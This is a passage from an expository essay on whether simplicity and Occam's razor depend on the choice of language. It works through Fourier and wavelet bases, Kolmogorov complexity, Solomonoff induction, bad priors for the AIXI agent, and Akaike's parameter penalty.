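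Ordinary changes of variable have similar but milder effects. A circle of radius a has the equation r = a in polar coordinates and x² + y² = a² in Cartesian coordinates. Exponential growth is a curve on a linear scale and a straight line on a logarithmic one.

The problem also arises in Large Language Bayes, a statistical method from recent AI research. A language model writes candidate statistical models from a text description, and the method weights them by how probable they make the data. That probability does not depend on the coordinates, but it is hard to compute, so the method substitutes a lower bound, which it obtains by approximating the likely parameter values with independent bell curves. A bell curve may fit a parameter's logarithm well but the parameter itself badly. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (2026) shows that, because of this approximation,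 the same model can get different weights in two coordinate systems, and argues that no choice of prior can justify this. Its tests covered three problems and six language models. More flexible approximations reduce the discrepancy but do not remove it.

### Complexity as a matter of encoding

According to Webb's *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, the philosopher Mario Bunge held in 1963 that a theory's complexity depends entirely on the language that encodes it, and that it is indefensible to make a theory's acceptability depend on that language. Even if the world is intrinsically simple, there is no reason to expect short sentences in an arbitrary language to reflect its simplicity.

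Webb's illustration uses two rules for classifying people by age. One applies to ages from 20 to 40, and the other to ages from 20 to 30 or from 30 to 40. The second is longer, but it covers the same people, so it cannot be less accurate. This is an argument against measuring simplicity by counting the symbols in a particular statement of a hypothesis. Description length in the usual sense avoids the problem because it is the length of a hypothesis's shortest expression, which is the same for both rules. Bunge's claim applies even to description length, because the shortest expression changes with the language.

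Webb also ran an experiment with C4.5, then a standard program for learning decision trees, which classify objects through a series of tests on their attributes. C4.5 stops adding tests once the tree accounts adequately for the training data. Webb wrote a second program that adds branches in regions where no training object lies, on the assumption that similar objects tend to belong to the same class. The larger trees classify every training object as before, but on a variety of common learning tasks they were on average more accurate on new objects. This is good evidence against using the number of branches as a guide to accuracy, but weaker evidence against simplicity in general, because the larger tree might have a shorter description than the smaller one in a language with a short expression for "similar to most of its neighbours".

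Similarity also depends on representation. Webb points out that 16 is closer to 2 than to 64 on a linear scale, but closer to 64 on a logarithmic one. The assumption behind the second program therefore depends on a choice of scale, much as Occam's razor depends on a choice of language.

Mathematical proofs of the razor do not obviously escape this objection either. Webb objects that the proofs from learning theory apply to any systematic preference for a small set of hypotheses, whether or not its members are simple. Daniel Herrmann recently went further and claimed that equally efficient "Anti-Occam" algorithms can favour the most complex hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that Herrmann leaves out key elements of Occam algorithms, and that these rule out the Anti-Occam versions. They describe Occam algorithms as a pragmatic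 basis for practical methods, not as a failed justification of the razor. Even if they are right, this does little damage to relativism, which needs only an algorithm that prefers short descriptions in a grue-like language, not one that prefers long descriptions.

### The argument in premises

The examples support an argument with six premises. Four of them are where other positions on simplicity part company with the relativist.

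1. The simplicity in an Occam-style argument is the length of a single hypothesis's description. Those who locate simplicity in families of hypotheses deny this. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) makes the relevant distinction, between the bits needed for one hypothesis and the bits needed to specify an arbitrary member of a class.
2. For any two hypotheses, one language gives the first the shorter description and another gives it to the second.
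3. Languages disagree by enough to matter. Those who think a change of language costs only a constant deny this.
4. Nothing we know before seeing the data makes one language the right one. Those who think the right language reflects knowledge of the world deny this, for instance by holding that green is a natural property and grue is not.
5. The data do not make one language the right one either. Those who would let the data choose the representation deny this.
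6. If a preference depends on an arbitrary choice of language, it gives no reason to believe a hypothesis or to trust its predictions.

It follows that a hypothesis's being simpler is no reason to believe it or to trust its predictions. The second premise is a theorem for orthonormal bases, as the tailored basis shows. The first premise can be disputed, because scientists often measure simplicity by counting adjustable parameters. In 1997 Scott DeVito used grue to argue that this count also changes with the description, but defenders of parameter counting reject his argument.

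Much of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Stipulating a language is easy, but, as Sober insists, it is hard to say why anyone should measure simplicity in that language rather than another. *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity* (2020) notes that scientists share no uniform language for stating theories. Measuring simplicity by the length of computer programs still requires choosing a computer to run them, and choosing the simplest computer requires first deciding how to measure the simplicity of computers.

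*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* rejects the fourth premise on the basis of measurement. It accepts that any theory can be rewritten as Ξ = 0, but denies that anyone can measure Ξ directly. A single direct measurement gives a central value with an error region around it, and that region must be convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points. A thermometer may read 20 degrees, give or take one, but never "either about 20 or about 30". On this account, two formulations are equivalent only if they allow measurements of the same precision, and a theory's complexity is the length of its shortest equivalent formulation. An earlier paper by the same author, *On the role of simplicity in science* (2014), accepted that both green and grue are perfectly measurable. The later manuscript argues that measuring grue becomes problematic at the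 changeover date.

The proposal does not solve the problem of the tailored basis, though it may solve the problem of grue. A change of basis is linear, so it turns convex regions into convex regions. Random measurement errors also look the same in every orthonormal basis. The one coefficient of a tailored basis is therefore as measurable as the amplitude of a sine.

### Goodman's answer: the words with a history

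Goodman accepted that the definitions of "green" and "grue" are symmetrical, but he held that "green" is a better guide to the future because of its history. People have used it in many successful predictions and have never used "grue" in any. He called this record of use entrenchment and held that we should prefer hypotheses whose predicates are better entrenched.

Entrenchment favors "green" over "grue" only because of what people have said, since every emerald that confirmed a prediction of green would have confirmed a prediction of grue equally well. It is a good description of how people choose hypotheses, but its critics can fairly ask why a habit of speech should be evidence about emeralds after 2050.

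Bonk (2023), in *Functionspaces, simplicity and curve fitting*, argues that scientists call a family of functions simple when it has often worked before. Straight lines seem simplest because every quantitative science has found straight-line laws. Electrical engineers treat sines and cosines as simple because they have used them so successfully to represent oscillations. Any function could have come to seem simple if nature and scientific practice had been different, and different fields can rank functions differently. Bonk suggests that astronomers may have kept using circles to describe planetary motion more because circles had worked well than because of Platonic ideals. If judgements of simplicity track past success, they are a kind of inductive evidence, which makes it reasonable to prefer the simpler hypothesis.

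Bonk also maintains that people rank functions by simplicity before counting any parameters. For example, Bonk takes sin x to be simpler than sin x + cos x. But the sum equals √2 sin(x + π/4), a single sine with a larger amplitude and a phase shift. Whether the sum looks like one wave or two depends on whether the language has separate words for sine and cosine or one word for a wave with a phase.

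Sinusoids are more entrenched than wavelets if we measure entrenchment by length of use. Joseph Fourier published his theory of heat in 1822, while Alfréd Haar introduced his basis in 1910 and wavelets became a common tool only in the 1980s. If we rank the two functions by the entrenchment of the basis that makes each short, the wave is simpler than the step. This ranking is a poor fit for a lamp that someone switches on at noon, because its brightness changes as a step. People have also used sinusoids for so long partly because they are convenient, which is not evidence that a given signal will be a wave.

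One could count records separately for each field, as Bonk's account allows. Sinusoids would then have the better record for electrical oscillations, and wavelets for images with sharp edges. This is more sensible, but the choice then depends mostly on knowledge about lamps, circuits and images, and much less on the age of the vocabulary. Counting steps instead of wavelets doesn't settle the matter, since people have described things as switching on and off for at least as long as they have described them as waves. Entrenchment does rule out the basis tailored to an arbitrary list, which has no record at all, but it would also have counted against wavelets when they were new.

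Goodman separately developed a formal measure of the simplicity of a theory's vocabulary. Roughly, a system of predicates is more complex if it can express more. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one axiom of the measure is that if predicates of one kind can always be replaced by predicates of another, the first kind is not more complex than the second. Critics object that the measure fails to distinguish Copernican from Ptolemaic astronomy, whose vocabularies are plausibly equally rich. Applied to bases, the measure would always give a tie, because every orthonormal basis for N points can express the same functions.

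### What survives if the ordering is arbitrary

A weak form of Occam's razor holds even if the relativist is right about everything. Number the hypotheses 1, 2, 3 and so on, in any order, and give them probabilities that add up to 1. For any positive number ε, there is a point in the list after which the remaining hypotheses have a total probability below ε. Otherwise the sum would exceed 1. Qiaochu Yuan pointed this out in a comment on the forum post *Against Occam’s Razor*, adding that "complexity" can mean absolutely anything in the argument. If the numbering runs from simple to complex in some language, the hypotheses that are very complex in that language must be improbable as a group. The forum post *A Proof of Occam's Razor* gives a similar proof for any language with a finite vocabulary.

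Another post, *Blunt Razor*, makes the result more exact. Suppose there are infinitely many hypotheses, each with a whole-number complexity, and only finitely many have any given complexity. Then for any hypothesis h with a probability above zero, only finitely many others break the pattern by being both more complex and more probable than h, or both less complex and less probable. Only finitely many hypotheses are less complex than h, because there are finitely many lower levels of complexity and each contains finitely many hypotheses. Only finitely many are more probable than h, because if h has probability 1/100, for example, fewer than 100 hypotheses can have a higher probability.

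The weak razor has no bearing on whether a step is more probable than a wave. It requires only that probabilities eventually decline along an infinite list of hypotheses, and it allows any finite number of exceptions. Suppose a wavelet language lists the step first and the wave thousandth, and a sinusoid language does the reverse. Suppose also that the wave has a probability of 1/2, the step has 1/4, and the infinitely many other hypotheses share the remaining 1/4. These probabilities eventually decline along both lists, and they still do if we swap the values for the step and the wave.

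Sober notes that someone might also start from probabilities and construct a language in which the lengths of sentences match the ordering those probabilities give. A standard method gives a hypothesis of probability p a code of about −log₂ p bits. The wave, with probability 1/2, gets one bit, and the step, with probability 1/4, gets two. If the probabilities are exchanged, the step gets the shorter code. So for any starting probabilities, there is a language in which the more probable hypotheses are simpler.

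Even the eventual decline is guaranteed only if there are infinitely many hypotheses. A reply to Yuan's comment points out that people can write down only finitely many hypotheses in the lifetime of the universe, and that probabilities over a finite set can violate Occam's razor as much as one likes. With 1,024 sampled values of 16 bits each, there are 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ possible functions. Because this number is finite, the probabilities could rise from the shortest description to the longest and still add up to 1.

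## The view that a change of language costs only a constant

The relativist's third premise is that languages disagree by enough to matter. The step and the wave seem to support it, since at N = 1,024 the step takes one wavelet or 512 sinusoids. The opposing view is that simplicity depends on the language only up to a constant, which stops mattering once there is enough data. Someone who thinks in sinusoids can learn the definition of a wavelet. If that definition takes a fixed number of bits, then any function with a short description in wavelets needs at most those bits plus the short description, however many sinusoids it contains.

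### The invariance theorem

The result behind this view concerns computer programs, not bases. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived independently in the 1960s at the idea of measuring an object's complexity by its shortest program. Write K_U(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of x, in bits, on the universal machine U. The invariance theorem states that for any two of the usual universal machines U and V there is a number b such that, for every x,

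K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + b

To prove the inequality, let q be the shortest program for x on V. Because U can simulate V, there is a fixed string t, the translator, that makes U treat whatever follows as a program for V. Given t followed by q, U outputs x. The shortest program for x on U is therefore no longer than t and q together, so the inequality holds with b equal to the length of t. Since t does not depend on x, the same b works for every x. Exchanging U and V gives the same inequality in the other direction, usually with a different constant.

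In *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, Bédard (2025) constructs the translator explicitly by numbering all possible machines. U reads a message made of n ones, a zero, an n-bit machine number, and then a program for that machine. The ones and the zero give the length of the machine number, so the translator takes 2n + 1 bits. The theorem also covers ordinary programming languages. The shortest Python and LISP programs for a string differ in length by at most a constant that depends on the two languages but not on the string.

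For a constant to bound the increase in program length, U must accept V's programs unchanged after a prefix. Bédard mentions a universal machine that reads programs only in tally marks, so a 26-bit program would become at least 67 million 1s. This machine can simulate every other machine, but no constant bounds how much longer its programs must be.

A basis with a way of writing coefficients fails the condition more badly, because no list of coefficients can define a new building block. The gap between two such languages grows without limit. At N = 1,024, the step takes 26 bits in wavelets and about 9,200 in sinusoids. With about a million points, it takes 36 bits in wavelets and 9.4 million in sinusoids. The theorem applies only if each language can also include programs, for instance by starting every message with one extra bit that indicates whether coefficients or a program follows. It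 therefore does not contradict what the relativist showed about bases.

### The step and the wave in bits

The bit counts follow the rule from the first section, which allows 16 bits for each non-zero coefficient plus the bits needed to identify which coefficients are non-zero. For the step's 512 sinusoids at N = 1,024, the values take 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits. There are about 2¹⁰¹⁹ ways to choose 512 positions out of 1,024, so the positions take another 1,019 bits.

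| | Bits in Haar wavelets | Bits in sinusoids |
|---|---|---|
| Step, N = 8 | 19 | 70 |
| Sine, N = 8 | 115 | 19 |
| Step, N = 1,024 | 26 | 9,211 |
| Sine, N = 1,024 | 16,378 | 26 |

A translator from wavelets to sinusoids rebuilds the list of values from the wavelet coefficients by repeated sums and differences, then multiplies that list by each sinusoid in turn and adds up the products. In a language such as Python, this takes roughly 300 characters, or 2,400 bits at 8 bits per character. At N = 1,024, a user of sinusoids can therefore send the step in about 2,430 bits (2,400 for the translator and the rest for the wavelet description) instead of 9,211. At N = 8, using the translator would lengthen the description from 70 bits to about 2,420. A translator of this size first shortens the description somewhere between N = 256 and N = 512.

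Whether switching languages shortens the message depends on the total amount of material sent, not on the length of any one function. A user of sinusoids who has to send many eight-point steps of different heights saves 51 bits on each by switching to wavelets, but must also send the translator once. The total saving first exceeds the translator's length at the forty-eighth step.

A programmer can describe both functions without using either basis. The Python expression `[1]*512+[-1]*512` produces the step in 16 characters, or 128 bits. The expression `[sin(tau*i/1024)for i in range(1024)]` produces the sine in 37 characters, or 296 bits, if the language already defines sin and tau. Going from a thousand points to a million adds six characters to each. Both functions are therefore simple in a general-purpose language at any length. The difference between 26 bits and 16,378 bits arose because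 the user of wavelets was not allowed to write programs.

### Which comparisons survive a change of language

The theorem guarantees that two hypotheses keep their order across machines only when their lengths differ by enough. Suppose U needs at most b extra bits to run V's programs, and V needs at most c extra bits to run U's. If two hypotheses differ in length by more than b + c bits on one machine, they keep their order on the other. With translators of 2,400 bits in both directions, any gap above 4,800 bits preserves the order.

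The gap between the step and noise passes this test. A list of 1,024 values at 16 bits each has 16,384 bits, and Bédard gives the standard counting argument that almost no such list has a much shorter program. There are 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ lists but fewer than 2¹⁶³⁷⁴ programs under 16,374 bits, so fewer than one list in a thousand can have such a program. A step that takes a few hundred bits to describe therefore stays simpler than a typical noisy list in both languages, and so does the wave.

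But a change of language can reverse the order of the step and the wave. The step is 168 bits shorter in Python, while a dialect with a one-character command for a sine wave would make the wave shorter. Taking more samples doesn't prevent this, because the two programs hardly grow with N. So the theorem is an answer to a relativist who denies that the step and the wave are simpler than noise, but it doesn't settle the original question of which of the two is simpler.

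The theorem constrains the choice of language even less when some error is acceptable. Twenty-one sinusoids capture 99% of the step's energy, and specifying them takes about 480 bits, against 26 for the single wavelet. A 2,400-bit translator is longer than this gap of about 450 bits, so using it would not shorten the description. With a 1% error allowed, the situation is therefore the same as for the eight-point list, even with 1,024 points.

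### Solomonoff's prior and its error bound

So far the constant has concerned the length of descriptions. Its effect on prediction depends on how a learner uses those lengths, and Solomonoff proposed a way in 1964. Feed a universal machine a program chosen by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The probability that its output begins with the string x is

P(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

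A 26-bit program contributes one chance in 2²⁶, so short programs dominate. Each program has to mark its own end because otherwise, as Bédard explains, a program that ignores everything after a certain point would count again for every possible continuation, and the sum would be infinite. After seeing x, the learner predicts the next bit by comparing P(x followed by 0) with P(x followed by 1).

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, see this as combining Ockham's razor with the advice of the Greek philosopher Epicurus to keep every theory consistent with the observations. Solomonoff's learner keeps them all and gives the simpler ones more weight. Rathmanner and Hutter consider the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference arguably solved. No computer can calculate P exactly, but one can approximate it from below.

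If a program generates a sequence without any randomness, a learner that always predicts whichever next bit has more weight behind it makes at most K mistakes, where K is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Each time the learner makes a mistake, the programs that predicted the wrong bit held at least half of the remaining weight, and they now drop out. The total weight starts at 1 or less, so at most 2^(−m) is left after m mistakes. The shortest program that generates the sequence has weight 2^(−K) and never drops out, so m cannot exceed K.

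Solomonoff proved a similar bound for random sources. Let μ be the true probability distribution, and assume that some program can compute it. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, gives the bound on the total expected squared error, summed over all predictions, as −½ ln P(μ), where P(μ) is the prior probability of μ. Since P(μ) is at least 2^(−K(μ)), this yields

total expected squared error ≤ ½ × ln 2 × K(μ) ≈ 0.35 × K(μ)

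The total is finite although the number of predictions is not, so the predictions must converge on the true probabilities.

The choice of machine affects the bound only through K(μ). A machine that needs 2,400 more bits to express μ raises the bound by about 830, or by 2,400 mistakes in the case without randomness. Over ten million predictions, this is negligible. If the 1,024 values of the step are read as a sequence of 16,384 bits, a learner could make 2,400 mistakes and still predict most of the bits correctly. The eight-point list has only 128 bits, so a bound of 2,400 guarantees nothing. Leike and Hutter (2015) make the general point in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a learner may get every prediction wrong if the shortest program is longer than the number of predictions. These bounds are upper limits, so a learner may do much better.

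### Machines built to order

The constant can be arbitrarily large. Müller gives an example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), in which a string s records the results of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, s almost certainly has no short program, and its probability is about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine outputs s if its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, the machine drops that bit and runs the rest on the ordinary machine. The second machine is universal because it can run any of the ordinary machine's programs with one extra bit in front, and on it the probability of s is more than one half.

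Müller's machine is tailored much as a basis can be. A basis that included the step could make the wave look complex, but it would also disturb other functions, while Müller's machine lengthens every other program by a single bit. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, describe the same construction as burying a string's complexity inside the machine, and add that a machine can always be built to reverse the order of two given strings. A one-bit shortcut for the wave is enough to reverse the order of the step and the wave.

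Muhlstein (2020) draws the relativist conclusion in its general form in *The Relativity of Induction*. For any finite set of hypotheses and any order of simplicity one chooses, some universal language ranks them in that order. No finite amount of data changes this, because one can apply the same construction to the hypotheses that fit the data so far.

This is compatible with Solomonoff's bound because the two results choose the language and the data in a different order. Solomonoff's bound limits the errors that a language chosen before the data can cause, so enough data will overcome them. But for any data already given, there is always a language so biased that those data cannot correct it. Muhlstein accepts that a learner who fixes a language before looking at the data can succeed from any starting language. The objection still applies to anyone who picks the language afterwards or has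 little data.

Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity can also answer that the million bits are now in the design of the second machine, and the ordinary machine needs all of them to simulate it. The second machine needs only one bit to simulate the ordinary one. This reply is better than the equivalent complaint about tailored bases, because orthonormal bases are exactly symmetrical. Muhlstein claims that no language is simpler than any other, because each counts as simplest when it serves as the standard. That is true, but translation can take more bits in one direction than in the other, and this asymmetry might show which machines have information hidden in their design.

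### Bad priors for an agent that acts

An agent whose actions affect what it observes may never see the data that would correct its errors, though a learner that only observes eventually will. Leike and Hutter show that nothing like the invariance theorem can hold for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined by extending Solomonoff's method to action. AIXI assigns each computable environment a prior probability according to the length of its program and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

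Their main construction is the dogmatic prior. It takes any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button, and an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the prior uses a machine on which this environment has 100 times the weight of everything else. An agent that follows the policy sees the same things whether or not a departure would end its rewards, so its observations never reduce this environment's weight. The agent can expect at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, from departing, so it presses the left button as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

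Requiring translators to be short in both directions would not exclude a simple dogma. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. In the other direction, the translator has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and the threshold of 0.01, which takes few bits if the policy is simple. A second construction, the indifference prior, makes all actions look equally good to an agent with a finite lifetime. Every program on its machine starts with a string that scrambles the agent's actions, one bit per time step. All scrambling strings are equally likely, so what the agent does makes no difference to what it expects. This machine is easier to spot, because every program on it has at least as many bits as the agent's lifetime has time steps.

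The bound for prediction still holds despite these results, and AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes. The problem is that it doesn't explore enough. Leike and Hutter describe a variant that adds an exploration component, and its average performance approaches the optimum on any universal machine. But this variant has to try actions it believes are very harmful or dangerous, and an agent can also meet this standard by entering a trap where no action makes any difference. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions another remedy, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts on it.

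Curve fitting has a mild version of the problem whenever an experimenter decides where to measure. The two scientists with the variables y and v disagreed only about points they had not measured. If both are so sure of their own straight line that they see no reason to measure at x = 2, more measurements at x = 0 and x = 1 will never settle their disagreement.

### The search for a natural machine

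A machine-independent prior would remove the constant. Müller tried to derive one from the asymmetry of translation. After a universal machine reads one random bit, it may behave like a different machine from then on. The machine with the buried string, for example, behaves like the ordinary machine once it has read a 1. Further random bits produce a random walk among universal machines, in which machines that are hard to simulate should turn up rarely. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would be natural weights. Averaging over machines with these weights would give every string a probability that doesn't depend on the choice of machine.

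No such shares exist. Müller constructs an endless series of universal machines in which the first leads to the second with probability 1/2, the second to the third with probability 3/4, the third to the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on towards one. The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so a walk that enters the series has at least that chance of never coming back. Müller compares the series to a computer virus, since each machine simulates slightly modified copies of itself.

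The failure has a second source, which bears more directly on the choice of basis. Applying any computable renaming of strings to the outputs of all the machines leaves the collection of machines the same, so a method based only on how the machines simulate one another cannot distinguish the old names from the new. One such renaming swaps the list of values for the step with the list for the wave, leaves every other list unchanged, and takes only a few hundred bits to program. Müller suggests that any attempt to remove the constant must run into this ambiguity. The argument is persuasive for methods that use only the mathematics of computation, and it matches the earlier result about rotations and orthonormal bases. It does not apply to methods that also rely on something outside that mathematics.

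The shares do settle if the walk is restricted to a suitable set of machines. In Müller's example, whenever a certain string of bits occurs in a program, it resets any machine in the set to one particular machine. But a different string or a different reset machine gives different shares, so an arbitrary choice of set replaces the arbitrary choice of machine.

In an experiment, Delahaye and Zenil ran all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols, and all 256 of the simplest cellular automata, in which each cell in a row updates according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. They then counted how often each short string appeared in the output. For strings of three bits, the two rankings agreed once the strings were grouped with their mirror images and their negatives. The constant strings 000 and 111 came first, then the alternating strings 010 and 101, then the four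 strings with a single jump (001, 011, 100 and 110).

The agreement is slight evidence that machines nobody has tailored can have similar biases. It is only slight because three-bit strings fall into just three groups, and because the experimenters ran every machine on a background of zeros and again on a background of ones, which by itself favours equal counts for a string and its negative. It also does not follow that larger machines, or programming languages designed for a purpose, would agree in the same way.

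Other researchers give up on finding a single natural machine and design one for their purpose. Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), in *LT²C²*, call the choice of machine a fundamental problem for short sequences. They wanted to measure the patterns in strings that people produce when they try to be random, so they built a small language from operations that people plausibly use, such as printing and repeating. They left it too weak to compute the digits of π. A general-purpose language can express the rule behind the first forty binary digits of π, as it can for many other sequences, but no human reader would notice that rule. By this measure, people's strings were simpler than those of a random number generator. The language suits this study because the question was about people, and a question about lamps or electrical circuits would need a different one.

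Choosing the simplest machine is circular because it requires a measure of simplicity. *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity* makes a similar objection to the common claim that the machine does not matter for sufficiently complex objects, because what counts as sufficiently complex depends on the machine. Leike and Hutter similarly object that requiring a short translator to some reference machine "just pushes the choice of the UTM [universal Turing machine] to the reference machine".

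Özkural proposes to escape the circle through physics, by measuring a message's complexity as the volume of the smallest physical machine that could emit it. The universe itself then serves as the reference machine, so the measure doesn't depend on anyone's choice of programming language. However, science has no complete description of the universe as a computer, and Özkural concedes that practical problems would still need a large store of background knowledge. *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity* adds that if physicists chose their theories for simplicity, the regress starts again. According to Özkural, Solomonoff found an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information. He considered the dependence on a machine useful because the choice of machine can encode what the learner already knows.

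### An argument that relies on a "reasonable" language

Researchers who use Kolmogorov complexity in arguments usually have to proceed without a natural machine. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) is an example. The paper is about inferring what people want from what they do. A person's policy specifies what they do in every situation. To explain it, an observer needs a reward function, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. Many pairs of planner and reward function explain the same policy equally well, and one might hope that the simplest pair is the right one.

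They argue that simplicity is not enough to pick out the true explanation of a person's behavior. One bad explanation is that the person wants nothing and has a planner that produces this policy regardless. Another is that the person always takes the largest immediate reward, and that the reward is 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. A short program can build either explanation from the policy. No explanation can be much simpler than the policy, because a short program can recover the policy from any explanation by applying the planner to the reward. So these two bad explanations are within a few bits of the minimum. A third bad explanation starts from the true one, reverses the sign of the reward and makes the planner seek the worst outcome instead of the best. The two reversals cancel, so the policy stays the same. This explanation is about as simple as the true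 one but gets everything the person wants backwards.

Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their results depend on the language. In a language that encodes the true pair as the single symbol 0 and every other pair as a very long string, the simplest explanation is the right one. They therefore state their results for a "reasonable" language and acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem. They list six basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward or changing the signs of both, and argue that any reasonable language should express each of them briefly.

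A reasonable language in this argument must also let one program operate on the output of another with few extra bits. Suppose Müller's construction gives the true pair the one-bit program 0. The resulting machine can still express each of the six operations with a program only one bit longer than before. But it has no short way to apply them to the output of program 0, because the ordinary machine inside it has no access to that pair. The true pair then has a one-bit program, but the shortest program for its reversal is no shorter than before.

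With that addition the assumption looks modest. It excludes only languages that contain the answer in advance, so the researchers do not have to single out one language. On a machine with a shortcut to one person's true wants, everyone else's explanation and its reversal would still be nearly the same length. The outcome of the argument about the step and the wave, however, depends on a couple of hundred bits, and two languages can differ by that much merely because one of them has a built-in command for a sine.

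## The view that simplicity belongs to families of hypotheses

Many statisticians and philosophers hold that simplicity belongs to families of hypotheses, and that a family is simple if it can accommodate few patterns of data. They reject the relativist's first premise, that simplicity is the length of a single function's description. Without that premise, a built-in command for a sine cannot reverse the simplicity ranking of the step and the wave, because how someone writes down a family's members makes no difference to how simple the family is.

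### Counting adjustable parameters

Forster and Sober defended a version of this view in 1994. Bonk quotes their statement that the number of adjustable parameters measures the simplicity of a family of hypotheses. They relied on Akaike's theorem, which subtracts one from the log-likelihood for each adjustable parameter.

DeVito (1997) used grue to argue that the number of adjustable parameters changes with the description. For example, y = a/r² and y = ab/r² give the same curves, but the first formula has one adjustable parameter and the second has two. Two parameters can also be combined into one. Alternating the digits of a = 0.13 and b = 0.57 gives the single number 0.1537, so a formula that separates the digits again needs only one parameter.

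Forster replied in 1999 that "number of adjustable parameters" is a loose name for a quantity whose role in Akaike's theorem guarantees that it does not depend on language. To judge this reply, we need to know where the theorem's penalty comes from.

### Where Akaike's penalty comes from

Suppose the data are N true values plus independent noise of variance σ², and the family consists of all weighted sums of k fixed members of an orthonormal basis. A least-squares fit keeps the data's components along those k members and drops the other N − k. On average, the noise has energy σ² along each basis direction, so the fit keeps kσ² of noise energy.

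The sum of squared errors on the data used for the fit is therefore (N − k)σ² on average, plus the squared distance between the truth and the closest member of the family. The average on fresh measurements at the same points is (N + k)σ² plus the same squared distance, because the new noise contributes Nσ² and the old noise in the fit contributes kσ². For a straight line (k = 2) fitted to 100 points with σ² = 1, the averages are 98 and 102 before adding that squared distance. With bell-curve noise, log L is a constant minus the sum of squared errors divided by 2σ². The gap of 2kσ² means that log L on the fitted data overstates the fit to new data by k on average, and Akaike's formula subtracts k to correct for this.

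The penalty counts the independent directions in which the fit can follow the noise. This number, k, is the family's dimension, and it doesn't depend on how the formula is written. Varying a and b in ab/r² moves the curve in only one direction, so k is 1. Packing two parameters into one number leaves k at 2, because the fit can still move in two directions. If a family is smooth but its members are not weighted sums of fixed functions, the argument holds approximately in large samples, because the members that fit well lie so close together that the family is almost flat around them.

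Forster's reply therefore succeeds against this kind of redescription. Bonk objects that a and b may stand for two different masses, as in Newton's law of gravity, and that merging them to suit a theory of model selection is ad hoc. But if the experimenters never vary the masses, their measurements depend only on the product, so the fit can adjust only that one quantity. If they use several bodies of unknown mass, the family makes separate predictions for each, and its dimension increases.

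The reply works less well against grue. Of the two scientists who recorded the same experiment, one used y and the other used v = x + x² − y. The lines y = a + bx become the curves v = −a + (1 − b)x + x², which still have dimension two, but so do the lines in v. Each family contains a curve through both observations, so Akaike's criterion gives both families the same score. The scientists can now agree on the dimension of each family, but they still disagree about which family to fit and about x = 2. Similarly, "a proportion p of emeralds is green" and "a proportion p of emeralds is grue" each have one parameter, so counting parameters does not favor either.

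They also can't break the tie by shrinking a family after seeing the data, because the derivation assumes a family chosen beforehand. A family that contains only the best-fitting line has no adjustable parameters and keeps the same log L, so it seems to avoid the penalty. But the line was still fitted partly to noise, and assigning it to a different family afterward doesn't change that.

Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, raises a different objection, that the criterion is unsuitable for finding the true theory. If a small family contains the truth and a larger one adds a single superfluous parameter, the criterion favours the larger family in about 16% of samples, however large they are. This is a serious defect for someone who wants to know which parameters are zero, but it matters much less to Forster and Sober, who claim only that simplicity helps with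 prediction.

### One parameter that does the work of many

In *Simplicity and Model Selection*, Rochefort-Maranda (2015) gives an example in which the raw count of adjustable parameters is useless. He simulated 200 noisy observations of a sum of three bell-shaped curves. The best polynomial by Akaike's criterion had 11 adjustable parameters. He then used kernel regression, which estimates each value as a weighted average of nearby observations and has one adjustable parameter, the width of the neighbourhood. A penalty based on the raw count would be the same for every width, so the criterion would favour a width so narrow that the fit reproduces every observation, including its noise.

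Statisticians therefore use an effective number of parameters, which is the sum of the weights each observation has in its own fitted value. If every fitted value were a plain average of five observations, including its own, each weight would be 1/5 and 200 observations would give 40 effective parameters. For weighted sums of k fixed functions, fitted by least squares, the effective number is exactly k, so it generalises the quantity in Akaike's theorem. Rochefort-Maranda's best kernel fit had about 7.6 effective parameters. It scored better than the polynomial on Akaike's criterion and slightly better when he predicted each observation from the others. These results mean little, because he had chosen a curve with flat tails, which polynomials fit badly, but the example shows that a fit with one adjustable number can be as flexible as one with seven or eight.

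A more extreme example is the family sign(sin(ax)), which labels a point x with + if sin(ax) is positive and − if it is negative. If the points are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the binary digits of a/2π determine the labels, with 0 giving + and 1 giving −. Doubling x shifts the digits of ax/2π one place to the left, and whole turns don't change the sine, so the first digit after the point determines the label at 1, the second the label at 2, and the third the label at 4. For example, the binary fraction 0.1011, or 0.6875, gives the labels −, + and − at the first three points. Its last digit only keeps the sine at 4 away from zero. Then a = 1.375π, and the sines at 1, 2 and 4 are −0.92, 0.71 and −1. A real number has unlimited digits, so this single parameter can store any number of labels.

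### The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension

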